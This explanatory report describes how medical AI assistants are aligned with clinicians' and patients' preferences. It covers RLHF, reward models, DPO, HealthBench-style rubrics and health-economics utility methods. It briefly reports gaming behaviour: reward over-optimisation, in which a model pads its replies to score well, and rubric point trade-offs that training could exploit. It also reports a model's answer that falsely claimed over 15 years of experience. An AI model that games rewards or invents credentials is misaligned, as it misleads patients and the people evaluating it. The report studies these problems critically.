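# Eliciting clinician and patient preferences to align medical AI assistants

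## Why does a medical assistant need anyone's preferences?

A medical assistant is a language model that answers health questions from patients or clinicians. Some are ordinary chatbots that people ask about a rash or a blood test. Others serve a particular audience. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service that lets US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. OpenEvidence is a clinical information platform for doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

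Developers train and test medical AI assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers. For example, a doctor picks the better of two replies to the same question, or grades a reply against a list of criteria. The developer then trains the model to produce replies like those that did well. The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Somebody therefore has to decide whose judgements to collect and what to ask for, and that decision matters more when more people take the assistant's advice.

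### Who uses medical assistants

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. By late July the company's figure was over 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has reasons to count generously, but outside researchers also find that this use is common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that about a third (34%) used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful,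 though that does not show it was correct.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, from 65,689 US adults who had agreed to share them. Health and medicine was the most common of 28 main subjects, accounting for one conversation in ten, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

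Clinicians have taken up the tools just as fast. More than 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally. Much of this use was for paperwork, but nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. A survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors with its own AI tool, found that more than half of US physicians were using AI daily by November, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*.

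The most detailed data on how clinicians use AI come from a *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that period. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Answers to treatment questions contain many judgement calls as well as facts. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less likely to notice those judgements.

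### Probability and utility

To choose a treatment, a person needs to know what is likely to happen under each option and how much each of those outcomes matters. The economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, call the first "prediction" and the second "preferences". Decision analysts in medicine speak of probabilities and utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to a person, usually on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the standard model, a rational chooser takes the option *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

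EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Clinical trials, patient registries and better models all improve the estimates of *p*, but none of them supplies *u*. However large a trial is, measuring how often a drug causes nausea does not establish how much nausea a particular person should put up with for an extra month of life.

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) use two boys who might receive growth hormone to show what this means for a language model. Treating the first boy, who is eight, is uncontroversial. His height is dropping below the 3rd percentile for his age, his growth hormone peaks below 2 in a stimulation test where anything above 10 is normal in the US, and he has a rare mutation that disables the gene for the hormone.

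The second boy is fourteen and has always been at about the 10th percentile for height, which is short but not remarkably so. His hormone peaks at 8. He has no known mutation that affects height and no other known cause of short stature. His bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is, is fifteen, so he doesn't have the delay that would have suggested extra time to grow. The proposal is to inject him daily for two years with more hormone than a body normally makes.

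Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model, the same facts about the fourteen-year-old's case three times, asking it to take the perspective of the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents in turn. Isaac Kohane, a co-author, later presented the case at a hospital event covered by Harvard Magazine in *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). GPT-4 recommended treatment when prompted as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing it when prompted as an insurer's representative. The parents have different stakes, since they would oversee two years of injections and live with their son's disappointment if he stayed short.

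Some of the disagreement over this boy is factual. His peak of 8 is below the US cut-off but above the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries, so he would count as deficient in the US but not in those countries. Despite dozens of studies, experts still disagree about where the cut-off should be. How many centimetres a boy like him can expect to gain and how often side effects occur are also factual questions, and better data would narrow the disagreement on all three.

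Yu and colleagues judge that at least as much of the controversy comes from the trade-off between risk and benefit, which each party sees differently. The doctor may weigh rare adverse effects against the likelihood of little or no gain in adult height. The boy may feel that even a chance of 2 cm is worth the trouble. The insurer has to consider the price and what else the money could buy for its other members.

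Data alone cannot settle whether to treat, because the decision also depends on how a person weighs the gain against the burden. Call the chance of a 2 cm gain *p*, the value of the gain *b*, and the burden of the injections, including side effects, *c*. Treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, or *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the boy cares four times as much about the gain as about the burden, he should accept treatment at any chance above 25%. Someone who cares half as much about the gain as about the burden should refuse at any chance, because *p* would have to exceed 2. If studies put the chance at 40%, they will disagree, though neither is mistaken. A larger trial that moved the estimate to 45% would change neither answer.

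GPT-4's letter for the doctor and its letter for the insurer recommend opposite things, yet both could be free of false statements. A reviewer who looked only for factual mistakes would then pass both.

The line between fact and value is less clean than the formula suggests, because values also affect the estimates. Yu and colleagues give the example of eGFR, an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and helps determine who can receive a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, in order to make the equation more accurate. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly out of concern that it delayed Black patients' eligibility for transplants. A national task force then recommended a version without race that balanced performance against equity, which required a judgment about how much weight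 to give accuracy. The distinction between fact and value is still useful, because one can ask of most disagreements whether more data would end them.

### What happens if nobody asks

A developer cannot keep values out of a model by training it only on medical evidence. GPT-4 would have had a default recommendation for the fourteen-year-old even if it had not been given a role to play, and Yu and colleagues trace that default to its training data and the human feedback that shaped it afterwards. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, that feedback came from about 40 contractors. They were not hired to decide how much 2 cm of height is worth, but a model trained on people's rankings of answers picks up their preferences.

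Current models favour different values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses choices in concrete clinical cases to estimate how much priority models and physicians give to four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Both groups had distinct priorities, and the leading models varied considerably among themselves. A hospital that chooses a model is therefore also choosing a set of priorities, probably without knowing it. Developers also can't count on patients to correct a model's default priorities by stating their own values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), four models acknowledged the patient's stated values every time but on average moved their advice by only about half a point to one point on a five-point scale.

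Preferences matter for preference-sensitive decisions, which have more than one reasonable medical option and where the best one depends on what the patient values. They matter little for the eight-year-old, because almost any sensible set of values leads to the same treatment. Treating an arthritic knee is a preference-sensitive decision. Replacing the joint usually relieves pain, but it requires an operation and months of rehabilitation, and carries a small risk of serious complications. Exercise and painkillers avoid all that but leave many people with more pain. A retired hill walker may want the operation as soon as possible. Someone of the same age with the same X-ray findings, who is nursing a sick husband and cannot spend the spring recovering, may sensibly wait.

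Bundorf and Polyakova argue that any machine that gives expert advice applies the expert's preferences to everyone, and so ignores the differences between patients that the advice was meant to take into account. They add that patients often have no settled preferences about treatment outcomes until someone helps them form some. Both points complicate the plan of simply asking people what they want, and the first is a reason not to simply ask doctors.

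### Three things a preference can mean

Suppose a patient asks an assistant about a knee problem. An annotator (a person who rates, ranks or corrects model answers) sees two replies. One is long, has several headings and recommends surgery. The other suggests, in two short paragraphs, trying exercise for a few months. The annotator prefers the second.

A rater who prefers the second of two replies about knee surgery may have noticed that the first understates the recovery time, in which case she is judging medical accuracy. She may have found both replies accurate but thought the shorter second one would help a worried patient more, which is a judgement about communication. Or she may believe that people rush into knee surgery and that a few more months of pain are worth accepting for a chance to avoid it, in which case she is weighing health outcomes against each other on the patient's behalf.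 In all three cases, the developer's data will show only that she preferred the second reply.

The three need different judges. A doctor is well placed to judge whether the recovery time is right. Readers of the reply can judge its clarity better than a specialist who already knows the content. The patient should decide how to weigh knee pain against surgery, or at least the annotator's medical degree gives her no special authority over that choice. Disagreement also means different things. If two doctors contradict each other about the length of recovery, at least one of them is wrong, but two patients who differ about whether the operation is worth it may both be right about themselves, and an average of their answers would describe neither.

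In practice, the three are mixed together. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026), clinicians put their own questions to two randomly selected models and voted for the better answer. Of 1,571 votes, 153 came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and most of the rest concerned clarity or the use of references. The clinicians who gave reasons may not be typical. More importantly, the researchers had no category for a better balance of benefits and harms, so a vote cast for that reason would presumably have been counted under accuracy or "miscellaneous".

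*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons of answers, made by more than 736 clinicians who also scored the answers on separate criteria. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness also affects medical quality, since an incomplete answer can omit a warning sign. Even so, a developer who takes doctors' preference for an answer as a judgment that it is safer may be misreading them.

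Asking about each quality separately helps distinguish correctness from communication. OpenAI has physicians compare answers on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much they help with a health decision. None of these criteria specifically covers weighing outcomes, and if physicians consider it when judging how much an answer helps with a decision, they are the ones doing the weighing.

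The rest of this report depends on keeping these three meanings apart, because different elicitation methods (procedures that get people to reveal preferences or judgements in a usable form) capture different ones. AI developers use pairwise ratings, rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer) and reward models, which are trained on human ratings to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. Health economists have spent decades measuring how people value outcomes, using the standard gamble, the time trade-off and the discrete choice experiment, all of which make people choose between hypothetical options. The bodies that write clinical guidelines use Delphi surveys, appropriateness panels and the GRADE framework to turn evidence and expert opinion into recommendations. Five questions apply to every method: whether it measures what it is meant to measure, how it handles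 disagreement among experts, whether it can register differences between what patients and clinicians want, what it costs, and whether it treats the people who supply the judgements ethically.

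## How do developers collect clinicians' feedback now?

Developers who train a model on clinicians' judgements mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a shortened version of it. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

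### From a choice to a trained model

The developer gets the two replies to the knee question by asking the model the same question more than once. The replies differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Once an annotator has chosen the short reply, which suggests exercise, the developer stores the question, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The developer repeats this process for thousands of other questions.

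No team of doctors could read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer builds a stand-in for them. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, the reward *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model starts by giving the long knee reply a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 1. It then gives the annotator's choice,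 the short reply, a 27% chance, for a penalty of 1.31. Swapping the two rewards would cut the penalty to 0.31, so training moves them in that direction.

The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any prediction. A reward of 3 means only that annotators should usually prefer that answer to one with a reward of 2, not that the answer is good, let alone safe. The gap can also be the same in situations that a doctor would want to distinguish. If three quarters of annotators choose the short reply, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, whether all the annotators found it a close call or a quarter of them firmly believed in surgery.

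In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. A model trained too hard to maximise it will produce answers that score well but that people would not like, for example by padding every reply because annotators tended to choose longer ones. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

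### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers but needs no separate reward model. The developer trains the language model directly, raising the probability that it writes the chosen answer and lowering the probability that it writes the rejected one. Mathematically, DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and puts a different quantity in the place of the reward:

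*r*(answer) = β × log( probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training )

DPO treats an answer as highly rewarded if training has made the model more likely to give it. The constant β sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. DPO is simpler to run than the full procedure, but it uses a fixed set of answer pairs, so nobody scores the new kinds of answer the model starts to write during training.

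In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what DPO adds in medicine to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers without seeing bad ones. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on good answers and then applied DPO to each, using fewer than 5,000 training examples per task. The table gives the results for Llama 3. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

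| Task | Preferred / rejected answer | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection (F1) | Physician's diagnosis / the other diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Answer medical exam questions (accuracy) | Answer key / a random wrong option | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarise a hospital discharge note (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary / Llama 2's summary | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
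| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | One physician's decision / the other option | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Decide whether the message is urgent (F1) | One physician's decision / the other option | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Imitation was enough for the infection task, which has an explicit rule (white cells in the urine plus urinary symptoms). DPO helped on the tasks where the rule is harder to state. Mistral showed the same pattern except on urgency, where DPO gave no benefit (0.88 for the original model, 0.85 after training). Savage and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model to associate words with answers, while seeing good and bad answers side by side teaches it subtler distinctions, but they did not test this explanation directly. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time.

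The results are weaker evidence about clinicians' preferences than the method's name suggests. No clinician read two full answers and chose the better one in any of the five tasks. The exam pairs came from an answer key, and the message pairs came from one physician's decisions. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the final ones, so part of that gain may just be a closer resemblance to GPT-4. The study is good evidence that DPO can teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show whether DPO can teach a model how clinicians like an answer to be written or how anyone weighs one health outcome against another.

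### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

With any training method, the form of the feedback limits what the model can learn. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a training project at the Chinese company iFlytek, describes the usual forms of feedback and their weaknesses in medicine.

The simplest form of feedback is a score, say from 1 to 5, for how good an annotator thinks an answer is. But annotators use the scale differently. Suppose a lenient doctor would give the long knee reply a 4 and the short one a 5, and a strict doctor would give them a 2 and a 3. If the lenient doctor scores only the long reply and the strict doctor scores only the short one, the long reply will score higher in the developer's data, 4 to 3, even though both doctors prefer the short one.

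Pairwise comparison removes this problem, because a doctor who is strict with both replies still picks the same winner. This is one reason it became the standard format for RLHF. But it doesn't record how strong the preference is or the reason for it. A reply that omits a lethal drug interaction and a reply with a clumsy opening sentence can each be recorded as a single loss. Some developers ask annotators how much better the winner is, but Lambert reports that most then discard the answer and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the strength of preferences to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

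Written critiques preserve the reasons behind a judgment, and developers increasingly have language models write them. Geng and colleagues object that the models' critiques tend to be vague or to conflict with clinical guidelines unless they are grounded in professional standards.

Geng and colleagues propose rubrics instead. A clinician writes a rubric for a question rather than for one particular answer, and anyone can then see why an answer scored badly. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, so an answer can contain an unforeseen error without losing points. Because Geng and colleagues are promoting a rubric method, they have a motive to criticize scores and pairwise comparisons, but their criticisms hold regardless of the merits of rubrics.

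### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in May 2025. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its design to compare it with *ClinConsensus*, their Chinese benchmark from Alibaba. 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each one ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. GPT-4.1 then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. OpenAI also released HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that most models failed at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

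To get a score, the grader adds up the points that a reply has earned, subtracts the penalties and divides by the total of all the positive points. Here is an invented rubric for the knee question, much shorter than most real ones:

| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the small risk of serious complications from surgery | +8 | yes | yes |
| Says that recovery takes months | +6 | yes | no |
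| Asks what the patient most wants to be able to do | +4 | no | yes |
| Avoids unexplained jargon | +2 | no | yes |
| Claims that surgery is the only effective treatment | −6 | yes | no |

The positive points total 20. The long reply earns 8 + 6 − 6 = 8 points and scores 8/20, or 0.40. The short reply earns 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 points and scores 0.70. The benchmark score is the average score over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

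The rubric separates two of the three things that a preference can mean. The first two criteria and the last concern medical correctness, and the one on jargon concerns communication. The rubric does not capture the third, which is how much weight to give each health outcome. A rubric can reward a model for asking about values, but its points reflect the physician's judgement about answers. The +4 shows how much the physician thinks asking about the patient's goals matters to a good answer, not how much pain relief this patient would trade to avoid an operation.

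In April 2026 OpenAI followed up with HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians with patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and other physicians reviewed them in several stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI started from 15,079 conversations and kept 525. Some are ordinary requests and others are attempts to provoke a bad answer. The scoring adjusts for length so that a model cannot gain points just by writing more.

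OpenAI had physicians answer the same tasks in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. They scored 0.437, while the company's GPT-5.4 scored 0.481 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched with the benchmark, scored 0.590. A reply earns nothing for a point it leaves out, and doctors seldom write down everything another doctor might list, so the physicians' score doesn't mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. Zheng and colleagues found the same in China. Physicians there answered 285 cases, and other physicians marked the answers, which met an average of only about 10 of the 30 criteria.

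Small score differences between systems deserve little weight, because scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the health AI company TietAI, tested their own system, which scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The input mattered even more for an earlier version. In 115 of the 525 cases the user sends a follow-up message, and a common evaluation program gives the system only the last message. Giving it the whole conversation raised the score from 0.522 to 0.585 with no change to the system.

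HealthBench Professional has partly replaced the original HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for evaluating medical AI, ran eight models on both and dropped the original because it no longer distinguished well between the models. On HealthBench Professional, the project's ten top-ranked models all did better at communicating with patients than at clinical decision-making.

### How rubrics became rewards

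Developers soon noticed that they could use rubric scores as rewards, since both are numbers for how good an answer is. For each training question, the model writes several answers, a grader model scores them all against the question's rubric, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

The most fully documented example in medicine comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tried a simpler method, imitation. They had GPT-5.1 answer 3,000 HealthBench questions using the rubrics, then fine-tuned a small model on those answers. The small model's score on the same questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 questions it had not seen. It had apparently memorised what the rubrics required for each question without learning what makes a medical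 answer good.

Lyu and colleagues then built their own rubrics in four stages.

1. They collected 103,575 questions, each with a pair of competing answers, from public datasets in which ordinary users had voted for the better one. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 that were medical.
2. Three physicians voted again on each pair. They were unanimous on 55% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Each physician agreed with the original user only 60% to 64% of the time. The physicians' majority then replaced the user's vote.
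3. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.
4. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three.

The users who had typed in the questions, or others like them, had already said which answers they preferred. In the second stage, the researchers overruled those preferences wherever most of the physicians disagreed. This makes sense if the physicians had spotted medical errors but less sense if the users had simply found their preferred answer clearer, and the votes do not show which was the case.

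Correcting thousands of rubrics is slow, so Lyu and colleagues condensed them into general principles. They sorted the criteria by the urgency of the question, the uncertainty of the situation, the user's expertise and the type of task. They then grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to turn the groups into 119 principles. Under one principle, when only an examination could settle the matter, the model should avoid a definite diagnosis and state that it cannot examine the patient. For a new question, GPT-5.1 looks up the relevant principles and turns them into a rubric, with no physician involved. The researchers produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way. Their sorting scheme has no category for what the patient wants from treatment.

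They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with each type of rubric. It scored 5.2% on HealthBench Hard before training, 21.2% after training on the uncorrected drafts, 22.9% with the physicians' corrections, and 24.4% with rubrics made from the principles. Adding the extra questions raised the score to 27.2%. A larger model went from 15.0% to 33.4%, above the 31.6% scored by o3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025.

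So most of the gain came before physicians corrected any rubrics, although the drafts already reflected their votes. The corrections helped more on the full HealthBench, where they raised the score from 46.9% to 51.0%. Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but on a separate Chinese test of safety and ethics, the score was slightly lower with the corrected rubrics than with the drafts (81.7% against 85.3%).

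The physicians may also have had too little time to add much. The 111 physicians worked 632 hours in total, or less than five and a half minutes per example. If that total covers all their work, they had roughly one minute for each of three votes, a correction and a check. Geng and colleagues report that a single item of their benchmark took about 30 minutes.

Training on the physicians' medical rubrics also raised the small model's score on a general test of creative writing, from 13% to 55%. The rubrics are very unlikely to have taught it to write fiction. Much of what it learned was probably general, such as following instructions closely and covering everything a question asks for. If so, a good part of its improvement on medical questions also comes from how it writes. Lyu and colleagues say the method did not consistently improve multi-step reasoning.

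The arithmetic of a rubric matters more when it is used as a reward, because a model in training will drift towards whatever combination of points is easiest to earn. A third reply to the knee question might meet all four positive criteria but also claim that surgery is the only effective treatment. It would earn 20 − 6 = 14 points and score 0.70, the same as the short reply that made no such claim. Geng and colleagues designed their rubrics to prevent this trade-off. When they compare two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Medical quality counts only if the two are level on safety, and extras such as empathy come after that. In training, the penalty for one violation is at least as large as the highest reward an answer can earn for everything else.

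One of their cases shows why the veto might be needed. A couple who had lost an earlier pregnancy asked about a prenatal blood test. One answer was accurate and unusually kind, but it falsely claimed over 15 years of experience reading such reports. An annotator choosing between two answers might well have preferred it for sounding authoritative, but under the veto it lost to a plainer answer.

However, a flawed rule can veto a good answer. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics for this project, and physicians corrected them in batches of 500. One draft included a rule that vetoed an answer for disclosing that it came from an AI, because the user had written "if you are a doctor". The physicians reversed the rule so that the disclosure counted as a sign of safety.

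Other developers have copied ClinAlign's approach, sometimes with trouble. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a health model, built on the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6, whose developers used the approach to fix answers that omitted points the rubrics required. The first round raised the HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, but it lowered scores on a subset of the answers by 0.252 on average, so the developers undid it. They eventually reached 0.662 after cleaning the training data, which had taught the model to insert boilerplate from medical charts. Because the developers chose what to train on by looking at where the model did poorly on the benchmark, a high HealthBench Professional score is weaker evidence of quality for a model trained this way than for other models.

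### What developers disclose

OpenAI runs the largest physician programme with published figures. In June 2026 it reported that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, covering 49 languages and 26 specialties, had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, an average of about 2,700 each. The physicians note where an answer sounds too confident, misses context or should send someone to a doctor, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. A spokesperson told Becker's, a US healthcare news outlet, that many of the physicians who advised on ChatGPT Health had also worked on OpenAI's HealthBench test. Becker's' *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* names 13 of the HealthBench physicians, from institutions such as Mass General Brigham and Stanford. OpenAI therefore recruits the physicians, writes HealthBench with them and publishes its own models' results on it.

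OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians review 3,500 responses, comparing its models' answers with those of other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users get, above the other physicians on every criterion. This is evidence that doctors like the model's answers, though OpenAI chose the questions and the criteria.

The June account leaves out what instructions the physicians receive, what OpenAI pays them, how often they agree with each other and whether any patients take part. It also describes the rubrics mainly as a way to measure answers, so it is unclear how much OpenAI trains on them directly.

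Some Chinese developers give more detail. Lyu and colleagues paid $24 an hour and published their physicians' rate of agreement and the prompts that produced the rubrics. Geng and colleagues paid 10 licensed physicians $4 for each half-hour item. Zheng and colleagues report that 141 physicians built their benchmark and that each case took 8 to 16 hours of physicians' time to write, but they keep the exact terms of their vendor contracts confidential.

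The instructions given to physicians are OpenAI's most important omission for preference-sensitive decisions. A physician reviewing an answer about knee surgery could mark it down for recommending the operation, for not recommending it, or for not asking what the patient wanted, and the finished rubric would look equally professional in each case.

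## How do health economists measure preferences, and how does that compare with RLHF?

Health economists ask people directly about trade-offs such as how much pain a patient should put up with to avoid an operation. A physician who gives an AI assistant's answer a low rating for recommending knee surgery never has to state that trade-off. In some of the economists' methods, people value one state of health at a time. In others, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, and these methods use the same mathematics as a reward model.

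### Valuing one state of health

Suppose a researcher wants to know the utility of living with a painful arthritic knee, on the scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

The simplest method is a rating scale. The patient rates a health state by marking a point on a line from death to full health, and a mark 70% of the way along gives a utility of 0.70. Yu and colleagues point out that such scales do not easily account for uncertainty, which most medical decisions involve. The patient also gives up nothing when marking the line, so someone who rates a knee problem at 0.70 may still refuse any operation that carries a risk. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale and spread their marks along the rest of it, so the same knee problem will usually get a higher mark when listed with strokes and cancers than with colds.

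The standard gamble adds uncertainty to the choice. The patient chooses between living with the knee problem for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that either restores full health or kills them immediately. The researcher changes the odds until the patient has no preference between the two. If that happens at an 85% chance of full health, and full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected utility of the gamble is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The utility of living with the knee problem is therefore also 0.85.

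Many people would refuse the 15% risk of death that patient accepted to be rid of a bad knee. They dislike gambling with their lives and tend to overweight small chances of death. They therefore accept only very small risks, which makes the measured utility too high. A patient who finds the pain miserable but refuses any risk above 1% gets a utility of 0.99, which is almost full health.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The patient compares ten years with the bad knee to fewer years in full health. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten with the bad knee, the utility is 7/10, or 0.7.

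This calculation assumes that people value every year equally. Most people care less about distant years than about the next few, and the years they give up here are the last ones. They therefore give up more years than they would if they valued them all equally, which makes the utility too low. If a person values each year 5% less than the year before and answers "seven", a year with the painful knee is worth about 0.75 of a healthy one to her. Other people refuse to give up any time, perhaps because they have young children, and they get a utility of 1 however much the knee hurts.

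The same patient's knee problem can therefore have a utility of 0.85 by the standard gamble and 0.7 by the time trade-off, even if her view of it hasn't changed. Anyone using a utility from a published table needs to know which method produced it.

Because these interviews take a long time, researchers often use averages instead. Patients fill in a short questionnaire about their health, such as the EQ-5D, and a formula fitted to a large survey turns their answers into a utility. Yu and colleagues note that the group's average may not match the individual's own view.

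Best-worst scaling is easier on respondents. A person sees a short list of outcomes or treatment features and picks the best and the worst, then does the same with other lists. The answers give a ranking and a rough idea of how far apart the items are. But they don't show how much of one feature a person would give up to get more of another.

### How a discrete choice experiment works

A discrete choice experiment (DCE) is a survey in which people choose between options that vary in a planned way, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them. Al-Omari, Farhat and Ershaid (2022), in *Conjoint Analysis*, trace the wider family of methods to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in the 1960s. Marketing researchers adopted these methods in the 1970s to predict what people would buy, and health researchers followed in the 1990s.

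Suppose a health service wants to know how cautious a medical AI assistant should be when it tells people whether to go to hospital. A more cautious assistant will miss fewer emergencies but send more people to hospital who don't need to go.

The researchers start with interviews or focus groups to find out what people care about. They then choose the attributes, the features that will vary, based on what they hear. The two attributes here are how many emergencies the assistant misses and how many people it refers needlessly, each per 1,000 users. Drug companies already run studies like this for regulators. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft guideline that the US drug regulator is developing with its foreign counterparts, recommends involving patients in choosing the attributes. A study has room for only a few attributes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues,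 in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 DCEs about medical AI and found that they had between three and eight, most often six.

Researchers next choose the levels, the values that each attribute can take. Missed emergencies might be 1, 2, 4 or 6, and needless referrals 10, 20, 40 or 60. Al-Omari and colleagues relay advice to use single values rather than ranges, since a respondent who reads that something costs "5 to 10 dollars" has to guess what the researchers mean. The levels should also cover the range that matters in practice, because FDA's draft advises against applying the results beyond them. Researchers could not conclude much from this study about an assistant that refers 300 people needlessly.

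Two attributes with four levels each make 16 possible assistants and 120 possible pairs. Six attributes with three levels each make 729 assistants and more than 265,000 pairs, far too many to ask about, so the researchers select a small set of pairs. They try to make the attributes vary independently, so that low and high numbers of missed emergencies each appear with both low and high numbers of needless referrals. If every assistant that missed two emergencies also referred 60 people needlessly, the researchers couldn't tell which number respondents were reacting to.

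Each respondent then makes perhaps ten choices. One might be between an assistant that misses 2 emergencies and needlessly refers 60 people, and one that misses 4 and needlessly refers 20. Rating or ranking the options would take respondents less effort, but Al-Omari and colleagues say this doesn't force a clear trade-off. Choosing does force one, but as in RLHF, a choice doesn't reveal the reason behind it.

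Much of the work goes into preventing misleading answers. In its draft, FDA warns researchers not to label a level "good" or "bad", and notes that presenting the same change as a loss or as a gain can alter what people choose. Under the draft, researchers test the survey on a few patients who think aloud as they fill it in, then run a larger pilot. They might include a pair in which one option is better in every way, to catch people who aren't reading. They can also look for people who rush or ignore an attribute throughout, and for fake respondents generated with AI. According to the draft, most of these checks can only raise suspicion about a response, not prove that it should be removed.

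Finally, the researchers estimate the weights. They give each option a score *V*, which is the sum of its levels times their weights, and use a formula called the logit to turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

*V* = *w*₁ × missed emergencies + *w*₂ × needless referrals

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*V*A − *V*B)))

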